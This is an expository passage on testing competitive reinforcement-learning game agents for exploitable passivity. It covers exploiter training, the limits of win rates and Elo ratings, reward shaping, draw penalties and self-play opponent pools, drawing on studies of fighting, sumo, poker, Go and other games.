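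The experiment did not compare how much each policy waited with how badly its exploiters beat it, so it doesn't show whether caution helped. The draws are also hard to interpret. The exploiters trained with one of the algorithms used to train their targets and were not penalized for draws, so some of them may have learned to wait too.

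## Why win rates and ratings miss the weakness

McDonald and colleagues trained 60 exploiters to test 20 frozen policies. Many developers of game agents train no exploiters and instead test an agent against the game's built-in opponents, its own earlier versions, other agents or a few people, then report win rates or Elo ratings. If those opponents seldom punish passive play, a passive agent will score well, as Hide did in the invented example.

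### Built-in opponents

Luring *Melee*'s built-in fighter over the edge was one way to beat a script without playing well. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, found another when they trained agents to play Ryu in *Street Fighter II* against a built-in Ryu. One agent could choose a new action only once per second, which is very slow for a fighting game, yet it won all 100 of its test games. Another agent, which the researchers examined closely, mostly repeated the same few moves, and the script apparently could not counter the repetition.

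The once-a-second agent played the game's eleven other built-in characters, which it had not faced in training, and won 10% of 220 games. Another agent, which waited a random time of up to about a quarter of a second between decisions, won only 80% of its games against Ryu but 33% against the other characters. A developer who tested only against Ryu would have preferred the once-a-second agent, even though it won less often against the other characters.

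Nguyen and colleagues report that an agent trained from scratch against any one of the other characters can reach a 100% win rate against it. Each script seems to have its own weakness, so a perfect score against one mostly shows that the agent found that weakness during training.

### Earlier versions of the same agent

Developers who use self-play can test an agent against the copies of it they saved during training. Rho and colleagues did this with their final boxer, with 1,000 games per pair in each of three training runs, and it won more than 80% of games against every earlier copy. This is good evidence that the boxer kept improving and did not forget how to beat its old tactics.

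But the boxer had also trained against those copies. Rho and colleagues added one to the opponent pool every 2,000 updates, and the test used copies from the same range of training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the boxer would do against an opponent that plays unlike any of the copies.

A larger test of the same kind has the same problem. *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* saved a version of its boxing agent every hour for about four and a half days, for a total of 110. Each version fought every other version 100 times, almost 600,000 matches in all, and the Elo ratings rose over training. That many matches make the ratings precise, but all the opponents come from one training run. If no version ever learned to trap an opponent in a corner, the tournament can't show whether any version could escape.

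The win rate against the current training partner is even less informative. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents together in a game where each paints the tiles it crosses and the one with more tiles after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its partner stayed near 50% throughout, because both agents adapted to each other and forgot how to play against anyone else.

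A high win rate against the partner can also mislead. In another run, Singh left the agent's observations unscaled. By game 8,400, the agent was winning 97% to 100% of its recent self-play games, but it finished training with a 12.6% win rate against the random opponent.

These are single training runs in a small game, but they show how easily an outside opponent can expose a failure that self-play does not reveal. A random opponent wouldn't be enough to expose the weakness of a passive boxer, though, because random moves are unlikely to corner the boxer.

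### What an Elo rating leaves out

In a round-robin tournament every agent plays every other, which produces a table of win rates. Elo ratings reduce this table to one number per player. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that A wins is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance of winning. After each match, the system raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for more surprising results.

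The formula can be rearranged to give

$$\log_{10}\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{400}.$$

If we add up the right-hand side for A against B, B against C, and C against A, the ratings cancel and the total is zero. So if Elo favors A over B and B over C, it must also favor A over C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly only if the left-hand side, computed from that table, also sums to zero for every set of three players. Rock, paper and scissors violate this condition. They all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for each side when any two of them meet, even though the result is certain.

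Balduzzi and colleagues also found a cycle among real Go programs. They fitted ratings to eight programs, including these three:

| Match | Actual win rate of the program named first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network vs AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network vs Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen vs AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favorite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues get all three favorites right by giving each player two extra numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and adding $c_{A1}c_{B2} - c_{A2}c_{B1}$ to the rating difference for A against B. This term changes sign when A and B swap places, and its sum around a loop of players doesn't have to be zero, so it can represent a cycle.

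Ratings also depend on who enters the tournament. Suppose one rock player, one paper player and two identical scissors players all meet equally often, and the scissors players split their matches against each other. Rock wins two-thirds of its matches and paper only one-third. The fitted Elo ratings put rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 points below, which implies that rock beats paper 74% of the time, even though paper always wins. Similarly, a passive boxer's rating would rise with every extra copy of an opponent that rushes in carelessly.

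Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to deal with such copies. It treats the choice of agent as a game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and weights each opponent by its probability in that equilibrium. The two scissors players then share a single weight of one-third, and all four players get equal scores. But Nash averaging can only reweight agents that took part, so if nobody entered an opponent that corners passive boxers, it can't show what that opponent would have done.

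Cycles may not be the main problem in every game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that researchers have seen them in *StarCraft II*, *Dota 2* and *Age of Empires II*, but that many players can still be put in a consistent order. Even when Elo orders players correctly, it can be wrong about how often one beats another. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) examines players who can choose only rock or scissors. If a tie counts as half a win, a player who always picks rock scores 75% against one who picks at random, and the random player scores 75% against one who always picks scissors. Elo ratings that fit those two results predict that the rock player will beat the scissors player 90% of the time, but the rock player always wins.

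Draws can hide passivity as well. Elo systems usually count a draw as half a win, so an agent that stalls every opponent to a draw can have the same rating as one that wins half its fights and loses the rest.

Comparing ratings from different papers is also risky. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ratings depend on how each tournament was set up. Its own Elo scores come from each agent's win rate against a single baseline program with a fixed rating of 1000. An agent that beats the baseline 90% of the time gets 1382, which contains no more information than the win rate.

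### Ratings and exploiters in Street Fighter

Li and colleagues used Elo ratings, exploiters and human players to test the same set of *Street Fighter* agents. Both players controlled Ryu, with separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. The researchers compared five training methods:

- Independent learning trains the left and right agents against each other's latest version.
- Two-timescale learning does the same, but one side learns in much smaller steps.
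- Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all earlier versions.
- Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, draws earlier versions in the proportions of an equilibrium between them.
- League training adds agents whose job is to find weaknesses in the others.

Every method started from a policy trained against the hardest built-in Ryu. Independent and two-timescale learning then ran for about 50 million steps, fictitious self-play and PSRO for about 250 million, and league training for about 700 million. The researchers rated the ten best agents from each method in one population with the built-in opponents. Then they froze the highest-rated agents, trained exploiters against them until the exploiters stopped improving, and repeated this with three random seeds.

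| Training method | Best Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| The built-in opponent itself | 1395 / 1541 | – |

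In both comparisons, a large rating advantage came with almost no advantage against an exploiter. On the left, league training's best agent is rated 600 points above independent learning's. The Elo formula gives a player with that lead a 97% chance of winning. Yet exploiters beat the two agents 94% and 96% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. On the right, PSRO leads two-timescale learning by 598 points, and exploiters beat them 88% and 90% of the time.

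Even the 88% is a poor result, since an unexploitable policy in this evenly matched game would concede only 50%.

The built-in opponent's rating on the right side is also surprising, because it is higher than any trained agent's even though every method began with a policy trained to beat the hardest built-in opponent. The agents may have lost some of that skill while adapting to one another. Training only against the built-in opponent gave no better protection, since exploiters beat the resulting policy 99% of the time on both sides.

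Human players found weaknesses in the agents without using a training algorithm. The agents often defended when a person attacked, but players who stayed defensive and timed their low kicks well beat them fairly consistently. Li and colleagues don't say how many people played or how many games the human players won.

Li and colleagues did not measure passivity. The default reward for this game weighted damage dealt three times as heavily as damage taken, which would, if anything, encourage attacking. In the games against humans, the human was the cautious player, as in *Melee*, where the human player crouched.

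### A few games against people

People can try things that no trained opponent would, but they have little chance to in a handful of games. The four people who faced Rho and colleagues' sumo wrestler won two of their 20 games. If we treat the games as independent, this result is compatible with a true human win rate from about 1% to 32%.

The number of people matters separately from the number of games. If one player in ten would think to try a particular trick, a group of four would miss it about 66% of the time. Giving the same four people more games would help only if they kept experimenting.

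Win rates and ratings also depend on who the opponents are. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier *Pokémon* programs played on a public website, where opponents are often casual. Its own agents beat a professional, but only in a restricted version of the game where the agent trained and played with a single team. The best method for that version performed worse with more teams, so the win is weak evidence of how well the agents would play the full game.

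Longer series of games can show whether a person is learning to beat a fixed agent. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports results for two people who played another *Pokémon* agent many times. The agent won 27 of its first 36 games against one person and 21 of the next 36. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the next 17. The first person may have found a weakness, but the drop in the agent's win rate from 75% to 58% could easily be chance over so few games.

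*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger sample of 1,069 games between its agent and people, enough to estimate how the win rate changes with the opponent's rating. The agent would win about 68% of games against a player rated 109 and break even with one rated 132. These figures are useful for measuring average strength, but games spread over many opponents don't show how the agent would do against one determined person who played it hundreds of times.

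Stronger test opponents don't solve the problem either. Timbers and colleagues matched a badly trained agent in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, against a near-perfect equilibrium player, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy and can't be exploited, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Likewise, a very good boxer might narrowly beat a passive one without looking for the tactic that would beat it every time.

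### What exploiter tests can miss

An exploiter does look for that tactic but may not find it. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a chess program at several points in its training. The exploiters beat an early version but failed against all the later ones, probably because they never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Yet even the finished program could not beat Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, above level 5.

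The result also depends on the kind of exploiter. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned exploiter with *local best response*, a simpler method that looks a short way ahead using rules written for poker. They tested both on policies whose exact weakness they could calculate. The figures are winnings in big blinds per game:

| Frozen policy | Exact best response | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
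|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response does well against the policy that always calls because it assumes that its opponent will always call. It does badly against random play, where planning several steps ahead helps. A developer who used only one exploiter would have seriously underestimated how weak one of these two policies is.

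The obvious remedy is to use several exploiters and report the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with very large numbers of agents, uses three that differ in both algorithm and starting point. Each gets 50,000 practice games, and the study estimates the most successful one's gain by averaging over 1,000 episodes. It still describes the result as a lower bound.

A reported best win rate is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, trained an exploiter against ByteRL, the champion program in a digital card game. The exploiter's win rate peaked at 97.0% but averaged 90.1% over the last five measurements. Playing new games with the best saved exploiter would show how much of the peak was luck.

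Rubin's program, which searches ahead before each move, was evenly matched with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. Exploiters won 61.9% of games against Rubin's program and 90.1% against ByteRL. But Rubin's program used different settings in the two tests. In the head-to-head games, it considered 64 possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards and was not given the opponent's deck list. In the exploiter test, it considered 16 and was given the list. The experiment is good evidence that Rubin's program resisted this attack better than ByteRL did, but weaker evidence that two equally strong agents can differ this much in how easily they are exploited.

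Computing power also limits the use of exploiters. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day in their large games. An exact calculation is usually better where it is possible. In Leduc poker it takes 30 microseconds, while their exploiter takes 150 seconds. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues have since released exact calculations for five large games and used them in a comparison covering more than 7,000 training runs (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025). A physical boxing simulation has far too many possible positions for an exact calculation, so its developers will have to rely on exploiters.

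A successful exploiter may win through a weakness that hardly matters in practice. The Go exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained won by exploiting how the software scored the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the same game as a win for the other side. Even a real weakness may rarely come up in use. Someone who boxes against a robot for exercise may never find its weakness, while a weakness in a popular online game could become widely known among players within days. Developers therefore need both the average result and the worst one they can find.

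### What a test report should contain

For an agent that might be passive, a useful report would include the following:

- The full table of wins, draws and losses against each opponent, with the number of games. It should mark the opponents that the agent met in training. An Elo rating can accompany this table but can't replace it.
- The agent's engagement rate and number of attacks against each opponent, including the exploiters. Without these, nobody can tell whether a losing agent was passive.
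- The result of every exploiter run, including failures, with the algorithm, starting point and amount of training. The report should give the best exploiter's win rate in fresh games, next to the rate that an unexploitable policy would concede.
- A check that the exploiter works. The developers of a boxer could run the same exploiter against a scripted boxer that always backs away in a straight line. If it can't learn to beat that, its failure against the real agent means very little.
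- The number of human testers, their experience and their results in the order they played, so that readers can see whether they improved. Testers should know that the agent doesn't adapt, and have a reason to look for tricks.
- A description of how the successful exploiters and people won. An exploiter that traps a retreating boxer in a corner is evidence against passivity, while one that makes the boxer trip over its own feet is evidence of some other fault.

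## When keeping away is good play

A low engagement rate counts against an agent only if some other way of playing would do better, and sometimes none would. Suppose two equally equipped fighters score 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is 0. An agent that can always escape would never beat even a weak opponent, but it also scores 0 whatever its opponent does, so its exploitability is 0 − 0 = 0.

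However, the escape has to work for the whole bout. An agent that avoids 99% of attacks gets through 50 of them unhurt only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of the time. If one hit loses the bout, its average score is −0.39. An agent that wins a share $p$ of its fights averages $2p - 1$ by fighting, so running is better only if $p$ is below about 30%.

Human players have found tactics that come close to reliable escape. In *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*, the successor to *Melee*, some players avoid their opponents by repeatedly grabbing the ledge of the stage, a tactic called planking. According to SmashWiki, a reference site for the series, the balance of risk and reward usually favours the planker, and many players thought one character's planking was unbeatable. Tournament organisers responded by limiting ledge grabs.

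### Protecting a lead

Keeping away can also be right for a player who is ahead. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, work this out for a simplified game of robot soccer. At each step, a team chooses one of three plays:

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
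| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that wants the best average goal difference should always choose the balanced play. But when it leads by one goal with one step left, it wins 98% of the time with the defensive play and 95% with the balanced play. When it trails by one goal with one step left, it draws 25% of the time with the offensive play and 5% with the balanced play, even though the offensive play is by far the worst on average.

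McMillen and Veloso calculated the best choice for every score and time remaining in a 120-step game. A team that follows this plan wins about 50% of games and loses 35%, while one that always plays balanced wins and loses 44.2% each. The opponent in these calculations never changes its play, so the figures don't show how well the plan would work against a team that adapts.

A reward of damage dealt minus damage taken counts each point of damage the same, whatever the score. It therefore gives a boxer no reason to protect a lead or take risks when behind, unless the reward for winning is large enough to outweigh it. The boxer also has to observe the score and the clock to tell which situation it is in.

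### Waiting for mistakes

A player can also keep away, hoping its opponent will make a mistake. In Mohan's (2025) *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, an agent trained in a simplified tennis simulation won 98.2% of 500 matches against an evenly rated opponent. It returned about 94% of serves with a defensive block, and more than 60% of its shots in rallies were defensive lobs.

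Mohan calls these tactics rational within the simulation, where the opponent never adapts and long rallies have almost no downside. He expects them to fail against people who adapt, though he did not test this. He also attributes the tactics to a reward that penalizes lost points more than it rewards won ones. The reward values he lists don't fit that explanation well, because a won point adds at least 1 and a lost point subtracts at most 1.

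A smaller reward term, 0.05 for every shot that keeps a rally going, may explain more. Before adjustments for skill and fatigue, a lob wins the point 6% of the time, loses it 5% of the time and otherwise continues the rally. An ordinary baseline shot wins 9% of the time and loses 7%. A player who always lobs therefore wins 6/11 of rallies, or 55%, compared with 9/16, or 56%, for one who always plays the ordinary shot. But the lobber's rallies last longer, so they earn about 0.40 in continuation reward, compared with 0.26. Leaving out other bonuses, the total reward per rally is about 0.50 for lobbing and 0.39 for the ordinary shot, so the agent earns more by lobbing even though it wins slightly less often.

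A player can also exploit a learned policy by waiting. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program whose policy left bad moves a small chance of being played. An opponent that kept making neutral moves would eventually profit from one of DeepNash's bad ones. For example, if the chance of a serious error were 0.1% per move, DeepNash would have about a 10% chance of making at least one over 100 moves. Its developers fine-tuned it to stop choosing moves with very low probability.

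### Three fighting styles in Blade & Soul

The best comparison of defensive and aggressive agents playing against people comes from *Blade & Soul*, an online game with three-minute duels. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained three agents with different shaped rewards. All three gained 10 points for a win, lost 10 for a defeat, and also received reward for changes in either fighter's health.

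The aggressive agent lost 0.008 points every tenth of a second, or 4.8 points a minute, plus an amount that grew with its distance from the opponent. The balanced agent had smaller versions of both penalties. The defensive agent had neither, and its reward weighted its own health more heavily than its opponent's, in a ratio of 6 to 4.

The agents trained at the same time and regularly added copies of themselves to a shared opponent pool, so each met all three styles. At first, 80% of their opponents were the most recent copies, but that share gradually fell to 10%, which gave them more practice against older ones. Training took two weeks and covered the equivalent of four years of play.

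Oh and colleagues then had the agents play five professionals, including two former world champions, and delayed the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match human reaction times.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average match length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against an agent from ordinary self-play | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

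The defensive agent's matches lasted an average of 179.9 seconds out of a possible 180. At most about one match in a hundred can have ended ten or more seconds early, so nearly all its wins must have come at or near the time limit. It still broke even against professionals, which is a good result for an agent that rarely won early.

The aggressive agent did much better against people, but not against the agent from ordinary self-play. The professionals' comments suggest this is because people often need a break between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them one. A program doesn't get tired, so constant attack may have less effect on it.

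The samples are also small. If the aggressive and defensive agents were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 11–1 and 5–5 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. All the fighters belonged to the same close-range class, which may have suited the aggressive style. The professionals also chose how many practice games to play against each agent.

Another experiment is more informative about what makes a defensive agent weak. Oh and colleagues trained a second set of agents, each only against copies of its own style. They tested both sets against separately trained agents of the other two styles, over 7,000 games per agent. Training with a shared pool of opponents, as the first set had, raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5% to 75.3% and the balanced agent's from 72.1% to 79.6%. The aggressive agent's win rate barely changed, from 64.7% to 64.8%.

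Oh and colleagues explain that an attacker forces any opponent to fight back, so the attacker gets similar practice against all of them. Two defensive agents that train together probably see few determined attacks. The defensive agent's weakness therefore came largely from its training opponents, and the agent could become much harder to beat without changing its style. Nobody trained an exploiter against it, so a serious weakness may remain.

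Defensive agents can also be useful training opponents. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a robot player that trained against aggressive, balanced and defensive opponents, partly because the defensive ones were hard to score against.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, wanted to give *Street Fighter II* players more varied opponents. They rewarded a "defensive" agent for keeping its distance and firing projectiles. They gave a "coward" agent ten times as much reward for distance and penalized it for attacking. The defensive agent stayed farther away than an ordinary one and used slightly more projectiles, but Wang and colleagues did not test how exploitable it was.

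Their agents were generally strong at close range but struggled against opponents that relied on projectiles. Many of their special moves left them briefly unable to act or defend, which a distant opponent could punish. Keeping away would be good play against such agents. Similarly, people beat Li and colleagues' *Street Fighter* agents by playing defensively.

### Too much aggression in Generals.io

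In *Generals.io*, players gather armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained the over-aggressive agent mentioned earlier to imitate skilled human players, then improved it through self-play. Without shaped reward, it attacked so much that experienced players who defended well could hold it off.

Their shaped reward was for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. The agent then took fewer unnecessary risks and beat the unshaped version in most games. Straka and Schmid used a form of shaping that doesn't change which policies are best:

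$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r + \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a move, and $\phi$ measures the agent's material advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Ignoring discounting, an agent receives 0.1 for gaining land worth 0.1 and loses 0.1 if it loses the land. Over a whole game the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the starting and final values of $\phi$. The agent can't change the starting value and designers can set the final value to 0, so the policy that earns the most shaped reward also wins most.

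Best responses stay the same, so the equilibria do too. The reward for winning therefore did not make reckless attacks optimal. The unshaped agent had failed to learn policies that scored better under this reward, and the extra feedback helped it find them.

More training may have the same effect. The newer agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, which had no shaped reward, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to look for a weakness in a fixed policy, but the totals don't show whether that player improved.

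The newer agent also had a different network and did not start from human games, so comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of training time. A controlled experiment in the same paper is better evidence. After 24 hours, agents with shaped reward led those without it by 150 Elo points. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best unshaped agent was ahead of two of the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as the agents in this experiment.

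Before blaming the reward for a passive or reckless agent, a developer should check whether the behaviour earns the most reward available. Peaceful play did so for Fanti's agents, because their reward made killing an opponent not worthwhile, and the obvious remedy is to change that reward. The cautious fencers could have earned more, since others with the same reward learned to score much higher, so they may have needed only more practice or better opponents.

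### Caution that fits the situation

Racing drones are a clear example of agents that become cautious at the right time. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of small drones to race through gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap in the lead, but none for speed itself.

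In simulated races, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against an active rival and averaged 5.9. Once the rival had crashed, the drone's top speed fell to 8.7 and its average to 5.3. It also flew through the final gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3.

With no rival left, a drone on the six-gate track could collect 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points a lap by staying in the air. Flying faster would add risk and almost no reward. The drone could adjust to its rival's absence because its network received the rival's position and speed.

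The agent coped less well with a rival that had trained with a different reward and flew erratically. In three races against it with real drones, the agent crashed every time, twice while clearly in the lead. It had learned when to slow down in situations like those in training, but that did not prepare it for an unfamiliar opponent.

### Does the agent change when avoidance stops paying?

Developers can apply the same kind of test to a passive agent. They could start a frozen boxer with a lead and 30 seconds left, then start it equally far behind against the same opponent, and compare its engagement rate and number of attacks. A boxer that retreats just as much when it is behind probably has no other strategy. They could also replace an opponent that charges straight in with one that cuts off the ring, to see whether the boxer fights back when it cannot escape.

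A test of whether an agent avoids engagement too rigidly needs opponents against whom avoidance fails. Mohan's tennis agent won at least 98% of its matches against opponents of each of five different strengths, so it had no reason to change how often it lobbed, which stayed between 60% and 64% of its rally shots.

A frozen policy can also respond only to what it observes. Under a rule described in SmashWiki's *Tournament rulesets (SSBB)*, a player who exceeds the ledge-grab limit loses if time runs out, even with a lead. A person near the limit can leave the ledge and fight, but a bot whose network has no count of its ledge grabs can't respond to the limit. DeepNash could respond to a similar limit, because its network received the number of moves since the last attack as a fraction of the number that would force a draw.

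To pass, a boxer's attacks have to work, so attacking more isn't enough. Some of the most aggressive fencers scored badly, and a boxer that abandons a good defence for a hopeless attack has not improved. An exploiter could even take advantage of this by gaining a small lead and waiting to counterattack when the boxer comes forward. Developers should therefore train exploiters against the boxer both when it starts ahead and when it starts behind.

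## Training methods and rules meant to prevent it

If a boxing agent keeps retreating even when it is behind, it may never have learned to attack. In that case, its developers can change the reward or the rules. If it trained against opponents that never punished a retreat, the developers can change the opponents. Once someone finds a way to beat the agent, the developers can retrain it against that attack.

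### Temporary reward for basic skills

A simulated body that moves at random almost never wins a contest, so a reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) therefore rewards basic skills at first and then fades that reward out. Over roughly the first 10–15% of training, the weight on basic skills falls in a straight line to zero while the weight on the result rises, as in *CompetEvo*. In sumo, this took 500 rounds, or about 205 million steps. The warm-ups in *CompetEvo* and *RoboStriker* serve the same purpose. Gleave and colleagues later attacked the OpenAI wrestlers, runners and kickers trained this way.

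The humanoid wrestlers' skill reward gave 5 points per step for staying upright and −5 for being down, then subtracted the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and hard impacts. It didn't reward fighting or include any term for the opponent, but it brought the wrestlers together because both scored higher near the centre.

Bansal and colleagues found that the skill reward was crucial but had to be phased out during training. Agents that kept it throughout, in addition to the reward for winning, lost clearly to agents whose skill reward had faded. Wrestlers that kept it just stood up and moved to the centre. One kicker that kept it carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which was easy to defend against.

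The size of the reward helps explain this. Future reward lost 0.5% of its value per step, so earning 5 points per step forever was worth 5/0.005 = 1,000 points, the same as a win. Winning also ended the bout and stopped the per-step reward, as killing an opponent did in Fanti's survival game.

Agents trained with the faded reward still avoided each other where that made sense. One wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. In a race to reach the line behind the opponent, humanoids tried to run around each other. The method only gets agents to the point where they can fight, so they may still learn to hide if the final reward favours it.

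### Penalties for draws and stalling

In Bansal and colleagues' sumo game, the winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000, while both wrestlers lost 1,000 in a draw. A wrestler with a probability $p$ of winning a fight averaged $2000p - 1000$ points by fighting and −1,000 by stalling, so any chance of winning made fighting worthwhile. Under the milder draw penalty in *CompetEvo*, fighting was worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeded 25%.

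In the race, both agents likewise lost 1,000 points if neither reached its line. The other two contests could not end in a draw. A runner that failed to get past the blocker lost 1,000 points no matter how actively it had played, and so did a kicker that failed to score.

Even with the penalty, about 18% of humanoid bouts and 22% of ant bouts had no winner in a comparison of differently trained wrestlers. Bansal and colleagues did not train wrestlers without the penalty, so we don't know how many draws it prevented.

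The penalty also affects how to interpret the kneeling adversary's wins over these wrestlers. OpenAI's rules counted a fall before any contact as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss. If such a draw carried the usual penalty, the falling wrestler was already penalized as much as for a defeat, and the rule change explains less of the wrestlers' weakness than it first appears to.

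A heavy draw penalty can make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose a fighter has a 10% chance of winning if it attacks. In training, attacking averages −800 points and a draw scores −1,000, so the fighter learns to attack. If the real contest scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, attacking loses an average of 0.8 points per bout. An opponent could exploit this by waiting for the fighter to attack.

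Other parts of the reward may have left gaps in what the agents learned. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing otherwise. A successful goalkeeper earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 if it was still on its feet, because Bansal and colleagues found that this made defending look more realistic. The reward discouraged lying on the ground, so the runner and kicker had probably met few opponents that did it on purpose before they lost to adversaries that did.

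Rules can also penalise stalling directly. In the 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge, a robot received a fault whenever the puck stayed on its side of the table for more than 15 seconds, and it lost a point for every three faults. A robot that kept the puck for a whole 15-minute match would lose almost 20 points. The agent in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* lost a third as much reward for a fault as for conceding a goal. Its network also received the time the puck had spent on each side, so the agent could act before the limit.

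This rule is easy to apply because the puck is always on somebody's side. In boxing, a referee or a program would have to decide which fighter is avoiding the other. Tan and colleagues ended training bouts when the fighters stayed apart, which avoids that decision but also punishes the boxer who is trying to close the distance. The two-second rule in the Fencing Game applies only to the defender, so it doesn't prevent an attacker from waiting.

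### Practice against older versions

Changing the reward won't help an agent that has met too few kinds of opponent, and self-play can make that problem worse. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a team of language-model agents playing *Minecraft*. After each game, the language model revised the team's written tactics using a record of what had happened. The agents did not use reinforcement learning.

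After the team played 20 games against a copy of itself in a cooking contest called Dash & Dine, its average points difference against the built-in opponents fell from 3 to −5.2. In Mushroom War, where each team mostly tends its own plot, the difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 games. Schipper and colleagues explain that the opponent's strategy matters much more in the cooking contest, so tactics tailored to one opponent do more harm there.

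Each of these figures comes from about 15 games, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but another of their tests had a similar result. After five cooking games against one built-in opponent, the team outscored that opponent by 2.7 points in the next game but trailed the other opponents by 2.0.

The simplest remedy is to keep old copies of the opponent and practise against them too. When Bansal and colleagues trained each agent only against its opponent's latest version, one side often got ahead early and the other never recovered. They then tried different limits on how old an opponent could be. If $v$ is the number of the latest version, each opponent came at random from the versions between $\delta v$ and $v$. They trained sumo wrestlers with four values of $\delta$ and matched them against each other:

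| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins / losses | Ant wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Most recent fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Most recent half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| Whole history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

The best range depended on the agent's body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it.

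Training three policies at once, with each playing current and past versions of all three, was meant to stop opponents from tailoring their policies to each other. It produced a clearly better humanoid wrestler than ordinary self-play but made little difference for ants, perhaps because ants from different runs fight in much the same way.

All these are average results against similar wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues' victims had trained against randomly chosen old versions, and exploiters still beat them.

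### Choosing which old versions to play

In *fictitious self-play*, the agent repeatedly learns a best response to an equal mixture of all its earlier policies, then adds that response to the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock keeps adding paper until paper is so common that scissors does better. Over many rounds, the mixture approaches one-third of each. In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

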